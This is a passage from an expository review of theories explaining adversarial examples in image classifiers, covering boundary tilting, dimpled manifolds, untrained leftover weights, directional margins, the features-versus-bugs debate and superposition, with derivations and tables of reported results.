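which is the nearest point with the opposite score. Tanay and Griffin define a classifier as free of adversarial examples if reflection turns each class exactly into the other. The half-noise images meet this condition, because reflection turns a black right half white and leaves the noise alone.

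If reflecting across a flat boundary exchanges the two classes, it also exchanges their means, so the boundary must lie midway between the means, perpendicular to the line joining them. This is the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. Most real classes are not exact mirror images, so even this boundary can have adversarial examples, but Tanay and Griffin treat it as the boundary with the weakest adversarial examples.

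They measure how strong the adversarial examples of any other boundary are by reflecting the mean i of one class and comparing two distances, where j is the mean of the other class:

strength = arctan( ||j − m(i)|| / ||i − m(i)|| ).

The strength is high when the mirror image stays close to the original mean and far from the other one. Suppose the means are 2D apart and the boundary passes through the midpoint between them. Let the deviation angle δ be the angle between the normals of this boundary and the nearest-centroid boundary. The mean i is D cos δ from the boundary, so its mirror image m(i) is 2D cos δ from i. The points i, j and m(i) form a right-angled triangle whose longest side, 2D, joins the two means, so the side from m(i) to j has length 2D sin δ. The ratio of this length to the distance between i and m(i) is tan δ, and the strength is δ.

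If the boundary does not pass through the midpoint, the class closer to the boundary has stronger adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin's final formulas for this case swap the two classes' values, because a sign differs from the derivation in their appendix. The error has no effect when the boundary passes through the midpoint.

### Tilting the boundary without changing labels

Two coordinates are enough to show how a boundary can move close to the data without changing any predictions. Suppose that the class means are at x = 1 and x = −1, and that a second coordinate, z, is 0 for every example. A boundary through the origin, tilted by an angle θ towards z, has the score

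x · cos θ + z · sin θ.

Since z is always 0, the score of every real example is x · cos θ. This has the same sign as x for any tilt below 90 degrees, so no label changes. But the distance from either mean to the boundary is cos θ, which falls from 1 to 0.17 as the tilt rises from 0 to 80 degrees.

| Tilt | Shortest distance from a mean | Distance along x | Distance along z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | never reaches the boundary |
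| 45° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 89° | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

At a tilt of 80 degrees, the nearest boundary point to the mean at (1, 0) is (0.97, −0.17). The smallest change that alters the prediction is therefore almost entirely along z, even though only x distinguishes the classes. The directional margin along x stays at 1 as the boundary tilts.

The tilted classifier relies on z, but z never explains why two real examples receive different predictions. Finding out what drives a classifier's predictions on real data therefore requires knowing both the boundary's orientation and how much the data vary along each direction.

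Real data rarely have exactly zero variance in any direction of interest. Tanay and Griffin calculate how many labels change when the boundary tilts further, from an angle θ₁ to θ₂, and the data form a single Gaussian cloud centred on the boundary. The variance of the data is v_z along the tilt direction and v along the untilted normal.

If the cloud is round, the labels that change are those in two opposite wedges between the old and new boundaries. Together, the wedges contain a fraction (θ₂ − θ₁)/π of the points. A flattened cloud becomes round if one stretches it along z, and this stretching turns an angle θ into arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ). The fraction of labels that change is therefore

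(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ].

In their example, v is 1 and v_z is 10⁻⁶, so the square root is 0.001. The tilt goes from 10 to 90 percent of a right angle, or from 9 to 81 degrees. The tangents of these angles are 0.158 and 6.314. Multiplied by 0.001, they are small enough to equal their own arctangents to within rounding, so the fraction of labels that change is (0.006314 − 0.000158)/π, or about 0.2 percent. Many labels change only when the tilt is very close to 90 degrees. At 89.9 degrees, about 17 percent would have changed.

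### Three types of adversarial example

A tilt isn't always a fault, because the most accurate boundary may differ from the nearest-centroid one. Tanay and Griffin therefore sort adversarial examples by whether the tilt behind them improves accuracy:

- **Type 0** affects the nearest-centroid boundary itself and exists because the classes are not exact mirror images.
- **Type 1** affects boundaries that tilt no further than the most accurate linear boundary. Here, greater accuracy can compensate for the smaller margin.
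- **Type 2** affects boundaries that tilt further than that. A less tilted boundary would be at least as accurate, so the extra tilt has no benefit.

They expected type 2 to result from overfitting, where a classifier fits accidental features of its training examples. To test this, they varied the regularisation of an SVM, which limits how closely it fits the training data. They first replaced 5 percent of the half-noise images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below a 2.5 percent error rate on new images. A regularised SVM deviated from the nearest-centroid boundary by about 3 degrees. An SVM without regularisation fitted all the training images, including the pure noise, and deviated by about 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like fine noise, much like those of GoogLeNet, even though the classifier was linear.

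The experiment on MNIST 3s and 7s used seven levels of regularisation. The deviation was about 4 degrees at the strongest level and 83 degrees at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. Below that level, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weight vector turned towards directions in which the digits vary little. It never turned towards directions in which the digits don't vary at all, because tilting in those directions cannot help fit any training example.

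Regularisation no longer prevented the tilt when Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data first. Scaling each pixel by its own variation gave a test error of 1.2 percent, slightly better than without rescaling, but a deviation of about 86 degrees. With PCA whitening, which stretches every direction of variation to the same length, the deviation was almost exactly 90 degrees and changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter predictions. Rescaling reduces the regularisation penalty on large weights in low-variance directions. Both classifiers were more accurate than the ones without rescaling but also more tilted, so good test accuracy doesn't show that a boundary is upright.

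Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks also have type 2 adversarial examples, caused by overfitting and a non-linear kind of tilt. They did not test this on a deep network. Their evidence is that the changes look similar.

### Boundaries that cling to the data

In a deep network, the boundary can bend, so it may lie close to the data everywhere instead of leaning in one direction. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how training could produce such a boundary. The data manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet with the examples of two classes scattered across it. At the start of training, the boundary may pass well above the sheet in one place and well below it in another. Training pushes the boundary towards examples on the wrong side, while examples already on the right side have little effect.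 The boundary soon lies close to the sheet, and training then slowly bends it into shallow dimples that pass just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other.

Shallow dimples are enough because the network's score also changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet. An adversarial perturbation moves an input a short distance straight up or down, through the floor or roof of a dimple. Between neighbouring examples of opposite classes, the boundary crosses the sheet at a shallow angle, which Shamir and colleagues identify with the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described.

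In experiments with two or three input dimensions, Shamir and colleagues could see both phases. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. However, the distance was already small before training because a random boundary in a high-dimensional space tends to pass close to any given point.

They also measured whether adversarial changes leave the manifold of real images, which they approximated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. They split each adversarial change into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the table, the "length ratio" is the length of the whole change divided by the length of its part along the manifold. The last column shows how much farther an attack had to go when it could move only along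 the manifold.

| Dataset | Manifold dimensions / input dimensions | Length ratio, random change | Length ratio, adversarial change | Distance along manifold / unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The adversarial changes are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, at angles of 74 to 80 degrees. But a random vector is also nearly perpendicular to any surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and the adversarial changes are closer to perpendicular than a random vector only on CIFAR-10. The last column has the same limitation, because restricting movement to the manifold would lengthen the distance to a flat, randomly oriented boundary by about the random length ratio. Only the CIFAR-10 result exceeds that ratio.

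Shamir and colleagues report that the part along the manifold produced 8, 4 and 2 percent of the change in the scores on the three datasets. These figures add little to the length ratios in the table, which would already give about 7, 3 and 3 percent if the scores were linear. The autoencoder is also imprecise at this scale, since its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images lay 7.88 away from the originals on average, about 26 times as far as the perpendicular adversarial examples.

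The two kinds of change look different. In an image of an aeroplane, an attack restricted to directions along the manifold coloured the plane and shortened its wings to make it resemble a bird. The perpendicular attack added faint noise around the plane. Shamir and colleagues associate the perpendicular directions with what other researchers call non-robust features, patterns that a classifier can use but people don't notice.

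### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that one kind of tilt arises without any overfitting. They consider a network with m hidden units and the score

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i·x),

where w_i holds the incoming weights of unit i and u_i is its outgoing weight. All training examples lie in a linear subspace P of the d-dimensional input space, leaving ℓ dimensions perpendicular to P.

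The proof depends on how gradient descent updates the weights. For a training example x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is a multiple of x, or zero if the unit is off, so every update adds multiples of training examples to w_i. Since the examples all lie in P, so do the updates, and the part of w_i perpendicular to P keeps its random initial value. For instance, if a third input is 0 in every training example and its weight starts at 0.8, the weight will still be 0.8 when training ends.

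The leftover weights have no effect on real data, but they begin to matter as soon as an input leaves P. For an example in P that switches on k of the m units, Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are on and nine-tenths of the input dimensions are perpendicular to the data, the bound is about 0.47. It doesn't shrink as training continues.

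A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the prediction will change nearby, because units may switch on or off along the way. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, a change perpendicular to P reverses the sign of the score. Its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active units that push against the current prediction. The same direction works for every example in a class, and the opposite direction works for the other class. When most dimensions are perpendicular to the data and a fixed share of units is active, the required length is proportional to the score. For an example near the boundary, it grows much more slowly with d than the length of the image itself, which is about √d if each pixel has a value around 1.

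The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- The data lie exactly in a flat subspace.
- The network has two layers, and training changes only the first.
- The initial weights in the first layer are random, with a variance of 1/d.
- Training uses gradient descent on the logistic loss, without regularisation.
- For the second theorem, ℓ must be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d).

The last condition is very restrictive. For MNIST, with d = 784, it allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe it as a limitation of their proof technique, and the bound on the gradient holds without it.

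Both remedies they propose shrink the leftover weights. The first is to initialise the first layer's weights with a variance of 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, which keeps the perpendicular gradient below 1/√d. The second is L2 regularisation, which multiplies these weights by a constant slightly below 1 at every step. With a constant of 0.999, for example, less than 1 percent of their initial size remains after 5,000 steps. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, regularisation prevented a tilt that the SVM would have learned, whereas here it removes a tilt that was present before training.

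Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary farther away in the directions perpendicular to the data subspace but barely changed its distance within the subspace. The same happens in the two-coordinate example, where removing the tilt restores the distance along z without affecting the distance along x.

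Real images lie only approximately in such a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95 percent of the variance. Images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so training does change the weights there. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) shows that these weights change slowly. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance directions, where the loss curves most sharply. If the curvature in a low-variance direction is a hundredth as large as in those directions, each step may remove only 1 percent of the remaining error there.

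Slow learning along low-variance directions harms robustness most when the classes overlap in the high-variance directions. In the example of Haldar and colleagues, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but telling hummingbirds from insects requires a low-variance feature such as the presence of a beak, so the best boundary has to use it. A network can reach perfect accuracy long before its weight on that feature settles, and until then its boundary lies too close to the data. In their experiments, longer training and second-order methods, which adjust the step size to the curvature of the loss, made networks more robust. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the gains.

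*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) similarly separates attacks into "natural" ones along the manifold and "unnatural" ones that leave it. The two kinds of tilt do not explain transfer equally well. Two networks trained on the same data may neglect the same low-variance feature, but the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues describe come from random initial values, which differ between networks. The linear explanation still accounts for transfer better, and Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem that their model leaves open.

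### Does adversarial training remove the tilt?

If tilting causes adversarial examples, training on adversarial examples should remove the tilt. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured this in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* to explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. The gradient of the loss is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so if the boundary no longer tilts towards low-variance directions, the gradient should point along the data manifold, towards images of another class.

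Kim and colleagues checked the idea on two elongated clouds of points in two dimensions. An ordinary network's boundary tilted along the direction of low variance. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and stronger attacks during training reduced it further. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), they measured how far adversarial examples lay from an approximate image manifold. Adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to it, and stronger attacks during training brought them closer still. The image results fit the conjecture, but they don't measure the angle of the boundary.

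Shamir and colleagues explain the same observation differently, arguing that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The boundary moves away in the perpendicular directions while its distance along the manifold hardly changes, so the gradient turns towards the manifold. Removing a tilt would also increase the perpendicular distance and hardly change the distance along the manifold, so measuring the distances alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Measuring curvature might, because Shamir and colleagues expect deeper dimples to make the boundary turn more sharply.

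Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries after adversarial training, including between pairs of ordinary test images. This result favours the conjecture on this point, but wider dimples could also be flatter, and curvature measurements do not give the boundary's angle to the data manifold.

Other work from 2026, also only indirectly related to the conjecture, gives reasons to doubt that the tilt disappears completely. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues that adversarial training suppresses a network's sensitivity in the attack's direction but can shift it into other directions. In its experiments, the representation's overall sensitivity could fall sharply while its classes became less well separated. If the boundary behaves similarly, adversarial training could correct one tilt and leave or create others.

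*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) studied a version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Without a penalty for leaving the manifold, the adversarial examples drifted far from the images of their class. The penalty reduced this drift, especially for the rare classes, and made the network more robust on those classes.

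## What the distance to the boundary says about learned features

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that distances to the boundary reveal what a network has learned, even if the nearest piece of boundary often lies in a direction unrelated to the classes. In their view, a network's boundary forms only along discriminative features, which are directions that help to separate the classes in the training data. A short directional margin (the distance to the boundary along a given direction) would then identify a feature that the network has learned, and a long one would show that the network does not use that direction.

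### One useful direction among a hundred

They first tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions. The two classes differed along one direction, and the other 99 contained only noise with a standard deviation of 1. They rotated the data so that the useful direction did not coincide with any one input. A network with ten hidden layers, trained on 10,000 points, classified every test point correctly. They then measured directional margins for 1,000 points, using a version of DeepFool that searches only a chosen subspace.

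| Directions searched | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 useless directions together | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the useless directions | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the whole space | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

The boundary is much closer along the useful direction than along any other direction, as their account predicts. However, the median distance of 2.50 doesn't match their description of the data. They place the classes at +5 and −5 along that direction, so each class lies 5 from the midpoint, yet they describe 2.50 as the expected result.

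Their results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, suggest where the error is. For a flat boundary, the average distances of the two classes along the useful direction must add to the gap between the classes. The measured distances had a median of 2.49, and 90 percent lay between 2.39 and 2.60, so the gap must have been about 5, not 10. The points probably lay at +2.5 and −2.5, and the gap in the paper's definition is too large by a factor of two. The comparison between directions still holds, because all the distances come from the same network and data.

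Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that even a linear classifier has long but finite margins along the useless directions. They consider one step of gradient descent from zero weights on N examples. Every example pushes the weight on the useful direction the same way, so this weight becomes N times the size of the signal. The weight on a noise direction is a sum of N random numbers, so its size is typically √N times the noise's standard deviation. With 10,000 examples, a signal of 2.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the two weights are 25,000 and about 100. The second weight isn't zero because the noise in any finite training set correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and this gives the classifier a distant boundary in the noise directions.

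Chance correlations may not fully explain the deep network's result. Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the same kind of data, had a median margin of 38.3 across all 99 useless directions, about three times the deep network's 12.36. The deep network was therefore more sensitive to the noise.

### Why badly chosen directions hide the effect

In the last row of the table, the boundary is 27.90 away, although the subspace contains part of the useful direction. For a linear classifier, the directional margin in a subspace is

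|w·x + b| / ||w_S||,

where w_S is the part of the weight vector that lies in the subspace. A random subspace with S of the D dimensions typically contains a fraction √(S/D) of the vector's length. With 3 dimensions out of 100, this is about 0.17, so the boundary appears about 5.8 times as far away as along the normal. For logistic regression, that predicts a distance of about 14, and the measured median was 12.08.

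Random subspaces of the same size contain similar shares of the weight vector, so they all give similar distances to the boundary. The same problem occurs in two dimensions with the melanoma classifier that uses only the mole's edge. Its boundary is 0.5 away along the edge axis and can't be reached along the ruler axis. If an investigator measures along two axes turned by 45 degrees, the boundary is 0.71 away along both. The classifier then appears to use two features equally, but it uses only the edge, and both turned axes point partly in the edge direction.

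### Distances by frequency

In photographs, nobody knows in advance which directions are useful. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The researchers measured the distance to the boundary separately for each group of patterns, from low to high frequencies.

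In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far at high ones. In CIFAR-10 networks, the distances were much more even, which suggests these networks use features at all frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the measurements with random directions, the differences disappeared.

The pattern could come from the architecture instead of the data, since a convolutional network might respond more strongly to low frequencies whatever data it is trained on. To test this, they reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that low frequencies became high and vice versa. This loses no information, although people can no longer recognise the pictures. They then trained new networks on the transformed images.

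On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances reversed too, so the boundary was now close at high frequencies, where the useful information had moved. The reversal was not exact, so the architecture may still have some influence. Accuracy on MNIST was almost unchanged, but on ImageNet it was 68.12 percent, compared with 76.15 percent for the ordinary network. The control is less informative on CIFAR-10 because the original distances were already nearly even.

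### Removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the suspected features by keeping only the lowest 16 of the 32 frequencies in each image dimension, then trained new networks on the blurred images. In the new networks, the boundary was much farther from the images in high-frequency directions. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the original and new networks.

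| Architecture | Original network, original images | Original network, blurred images | Retrained network, original images | Retrained network, blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39 | 61.40 | 85.16 | 84.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 46.99 | 85.47 | 84.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03 | 27.45 | 89.67 | 88.51 |

DenseNet-121's accuracy dropped from 93.03 to 27.45 percent when the high frequencies were removed from the images, so its predictions depended on them. A new network trained without them still reached 89.67 percent on the original images, so they were useful but mostly replaceable. Adding them back did not harm the new network because its boundary, unlike the first network's, was not close in those directions.

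The original DenseNet-121, which had already learned to use high frequencies, also became insensitive to them after a few more epochs of training on blurred images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then trained a network on two sets of CIFAR-10 images, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies. Its accuracy was 86.59 percent on the low-frequency set and 57.29 percent on the high-frequency set. After 30 more epochs on only the low-frequency set, accuracy on the high-frequency set fell to chance, at 10.01 percent, and the boundary moved farther from the images in high-frequency directions. Another 30 epochs on both sets raised the accuracy to 59.11 percent and brought the boundary back.

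A direction can contain useful information even if the boundary is far away along it. Ordinary MNIST networks are insensitive to high frequencies, but a ResNet-18 trained on digits without their low frequencies reached 98.71 percent accuracy on similarly filtered test digits. The high frequencies were therefore informative, and the ordinary networks did not use them because the low frequencies were sufficient.

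### Small changes to the training data

A very small change in the data can determine which of two useful features a network learns. In another 100-dimensional dataset, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave a network two directions that could each separate the classes. Along the first, the classes lay at +ε and −ε, so one flat boundary could separate them. Along the second, clusters of the two classes alternated at intervals of 10, so the network would need a boundary between each pair of neighbouring clusters.

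When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating clusters and was almost insensitive to the first direction. When ε exceeded 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the flat boundary and stopped using the clusters. It classified all test points correctly in both cases. Moving the training points slightly along one direction therefore changed the margin along a perpendicular one.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think adversarial training uses the same sensitivity. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the training increased the margins most at high frequencies, even though the adversarial changes to the CIFAR-10 training images were almost entirely at low frequencies. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gained part of its robustness by ignoring useful high-frequency features that an ordinary network had used, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.03 to 82.90 percent.

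A few examples can also change the boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels and continued training. Around those images, the boundary moved much farther away in the original adversarial directions. It changed far less around 1,000 images they had not modified, and test accuracy stayed at 90 percent.

### Adversarial directions as useful features

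If a short margin marks a useful feature, the tiny changes that fool a network should contain information about the classes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claim that they do. This contradicts Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that overfitting causes adversarial examples in deep networks, since a feature learned by overfitting would not help to classify new images.

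Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each input, within a set limit, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but can predict the wrong label after an attack.

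Suppose one input is always 0.1 in the first class (y = 1) and −0.1 in the second (y = −1). Scaling it to unit variance gives f(x) = 10x, so y · f(x) is always 1 and the feature is perfectly useful. An attacker who can change the input by 0.5 can lower y · f(x) to 1 − 5 = −4. If the input were 5 and −5 instead, the scaled feature would be x/5, and the same attack would lower y · f(x) only to 0.9. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because y · f(x) is 1 for both when there is no attack.

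In their first experiment, they built a training set that contains mainly robust features. For each target image in CIFAR-10, they altered another, randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same final representation as the target, and then gave it the target's label. Features that the network ignored still came from the random image, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, they built a second set the same way with an ordinary network. The table gives percent accuracy on the original test images and after attacks of two lengths.

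| Training method and data | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training, set built with the adversarially trained network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training, set built with the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing the training data made a network considerably more robust without any adversarial training, though less so than adversarial training itself.

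The second experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". The length of the change was at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. They then trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

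In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they always chose the next class in the list, so each class's visible features were consistently paired with the same wrong label. A network that learned only those features would get almost every test image wrong.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy, % | Restricted ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
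| Random wrong class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Next class in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

All four results are far above chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and about 11 percent on Restricted ImageNet. So the small changes must have contained information that also helps to classify unaltered images.

This could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data may learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. Adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the architectures that reached higher test accuracy.

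### The published replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the attack might have added faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-class images, but only 6.81 percent after training on the next-class images. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-class result and apparently none of the next-class result. It may account for a larger share of the random-class result than Goh suggests, because Goh compares the 23.5 percent with the 88 percent total for Restricted ImageNet instead of the 63.3 percent total for CIFAR-10.

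*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images have not been adversarially changed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1 percent test accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly reached 49.7 percent test accuracy. Wallace argues that the labels transmit information about the first network, a process known as distillation. When he labelled pictures of clothing with a digit classifier's predictions, a network trained on them reached 91.04 percent accuracy on real digits.

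In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree that their experiment passes the first network's features to the new one, but they point out that the new network could classify real images only if those features were useful. Wallace's result shows that a network can learn useful features from wrongly labelled images even without the adversarial change.

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different initial weights, still answered correctly. These changes fooled the target 98.6 percent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary adversarial examples.

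Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 23.7 percent accuracy on correctly labelled test images. One trained on the non-transferable examples reached only 2.5 percent, but it scored 75.9 percent when he also shifted the test labels by one class, which showed that it had learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels. The changes had moved the images across the first network's boundary without adding anything useful for classifying other images.

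Nakkiran also built a dataset in which short margins come from overfitting. The images are almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent have the wrong label. A linear classifier withstood changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one epoch, the network was robust.

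Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples come from faults in networks and others from useful features. They claim only that fixing the faults will not remove all adversarial examples. They also deny that the dataset is the only cause of adversarial vulnerability, although *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later described their account as explaining it purely from the data.

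Nakkiran also objects that the definition is empty, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs such a feature by adding a useless, fragile component to a useful, robust one. An attack on the sum changes only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks could not have learned to classify real images from such changes, so their experiments support a stronger claim than their definition does.

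### Separating useful features from faults

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an individual adversarial example depends on useful features. Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the attacked network from different initial weights and average the copies' predicted probabilities. They measure how much this average changes between the original and altered image, then divide by how much it typically differs between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies also respond as if the class had changed. A value near 0 means the alteration affects only the attacked network, and they call such cases adversarial bugs.

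In ordinary networks, many successful attacks that made very small changes to the input exploited bugs, while larger changes mostly used non-robust features. The distance to the nearest boundary point may therefore reflect a bug peculiar to one network, even where larger changes in other directions would reveal features that many networks share. Adversarial training protected against small bugs and also made larger changes necessary to alter useful features.

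In a second test that supports the distinction, Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary adversarial examples were still assigned the same wrong class 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for non-transferable ones, which usually returned to the correct class. The network should still detect a feature it learned from varied images after such changes, whereas an accidental crossing of the boundary may not persist. Since similar networks can share a fault, agreement between the copies is only indirect evidence of a useful feature.

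They also re-examined the supposedly robust training data of Ilyas and colleagues and found that non-robust features remained. When each colour value could change by up to 8/255, a network trained normally on their reconstruction of the data was 2.0 percent accurate, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained one. Such changes can be about 1.7 long, well above the 0.5 used in the original test.

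### Features that share directions

A boundary can also be close because a network represents several useful features in too few dimensions for their directions to all be perpendicular, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then also changes the values the network computes for others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes this interference as one cause of adversarial examples.

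Suppose a network receives amounts of evidence a, b, c and d for classes A, B, C and D, and should choose the class with the most evidence. If it has only two dimensions, it might represent A and C as opposite directions, and B and D likewise. The scores for A and B are then a − c and b − d.

Suppose an input has a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and c = d = 0.1. Class A leads B by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The gradient of that lead is (1, −1, −1, 1), which has length 2, so the boundary is 0.05 away. At the nearest boundary point, the scores tie even though there is still more evidence for A (a = 0.575) than for B (b = 0.525). If the network had four separate dimensions, the nearest boundary point would be 0.07 away, and a and b would be equal there.

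The compressed network also has a boundary 0.1 away along c, although c should have no bearing on the choice between A and B. The direction is useful for identifying class C and isn't left over from initialisation, but it affects this choice only because C shares a dimension with A.

Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack on such a linear network and compared it with attacks that a standard search found. The cosine similarity between the derived and found attacks, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty dimensions. When each class had its own dimension, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

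Interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks arranged their features differently and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98 percent transferred.

For real images, they inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers. They then measured how closely an attack's effect on the scores of unrelated classes correlated with the overlaps between the classes' weight vectors. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. Some correlation is hard to avoid in two dimensions, because every class score depends on the same two numbers. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also considers this evidence less direct than that from the artificial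 experiments, because it concerns the final weights and not features recovered from earlier layers.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, had smaller errors on adversarially trained networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the measure is indirect.

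They also explain the mislabelled-image experiment by suggesting that an attack activates interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. A new network could then learn something useful from the altered images even if the attack direction doesn't correspond to any single feature. Stevinson and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary.

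### Are boundaries built only along useful directions?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues claim that networks create boundaries only along discriminative features. This conflicts with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, in which weights that training never changes leave a nearby boundary in directions absent from the data. The two results partly concern different kinds of useless direction. In the 100-dimensional test, the useless directions contained noise. A network that responded strongly to the noise would misclassify training points, so training would reduce that response. In the theorem, the data don't vary along the useless directions, so training doesn't correct the network's response to them.

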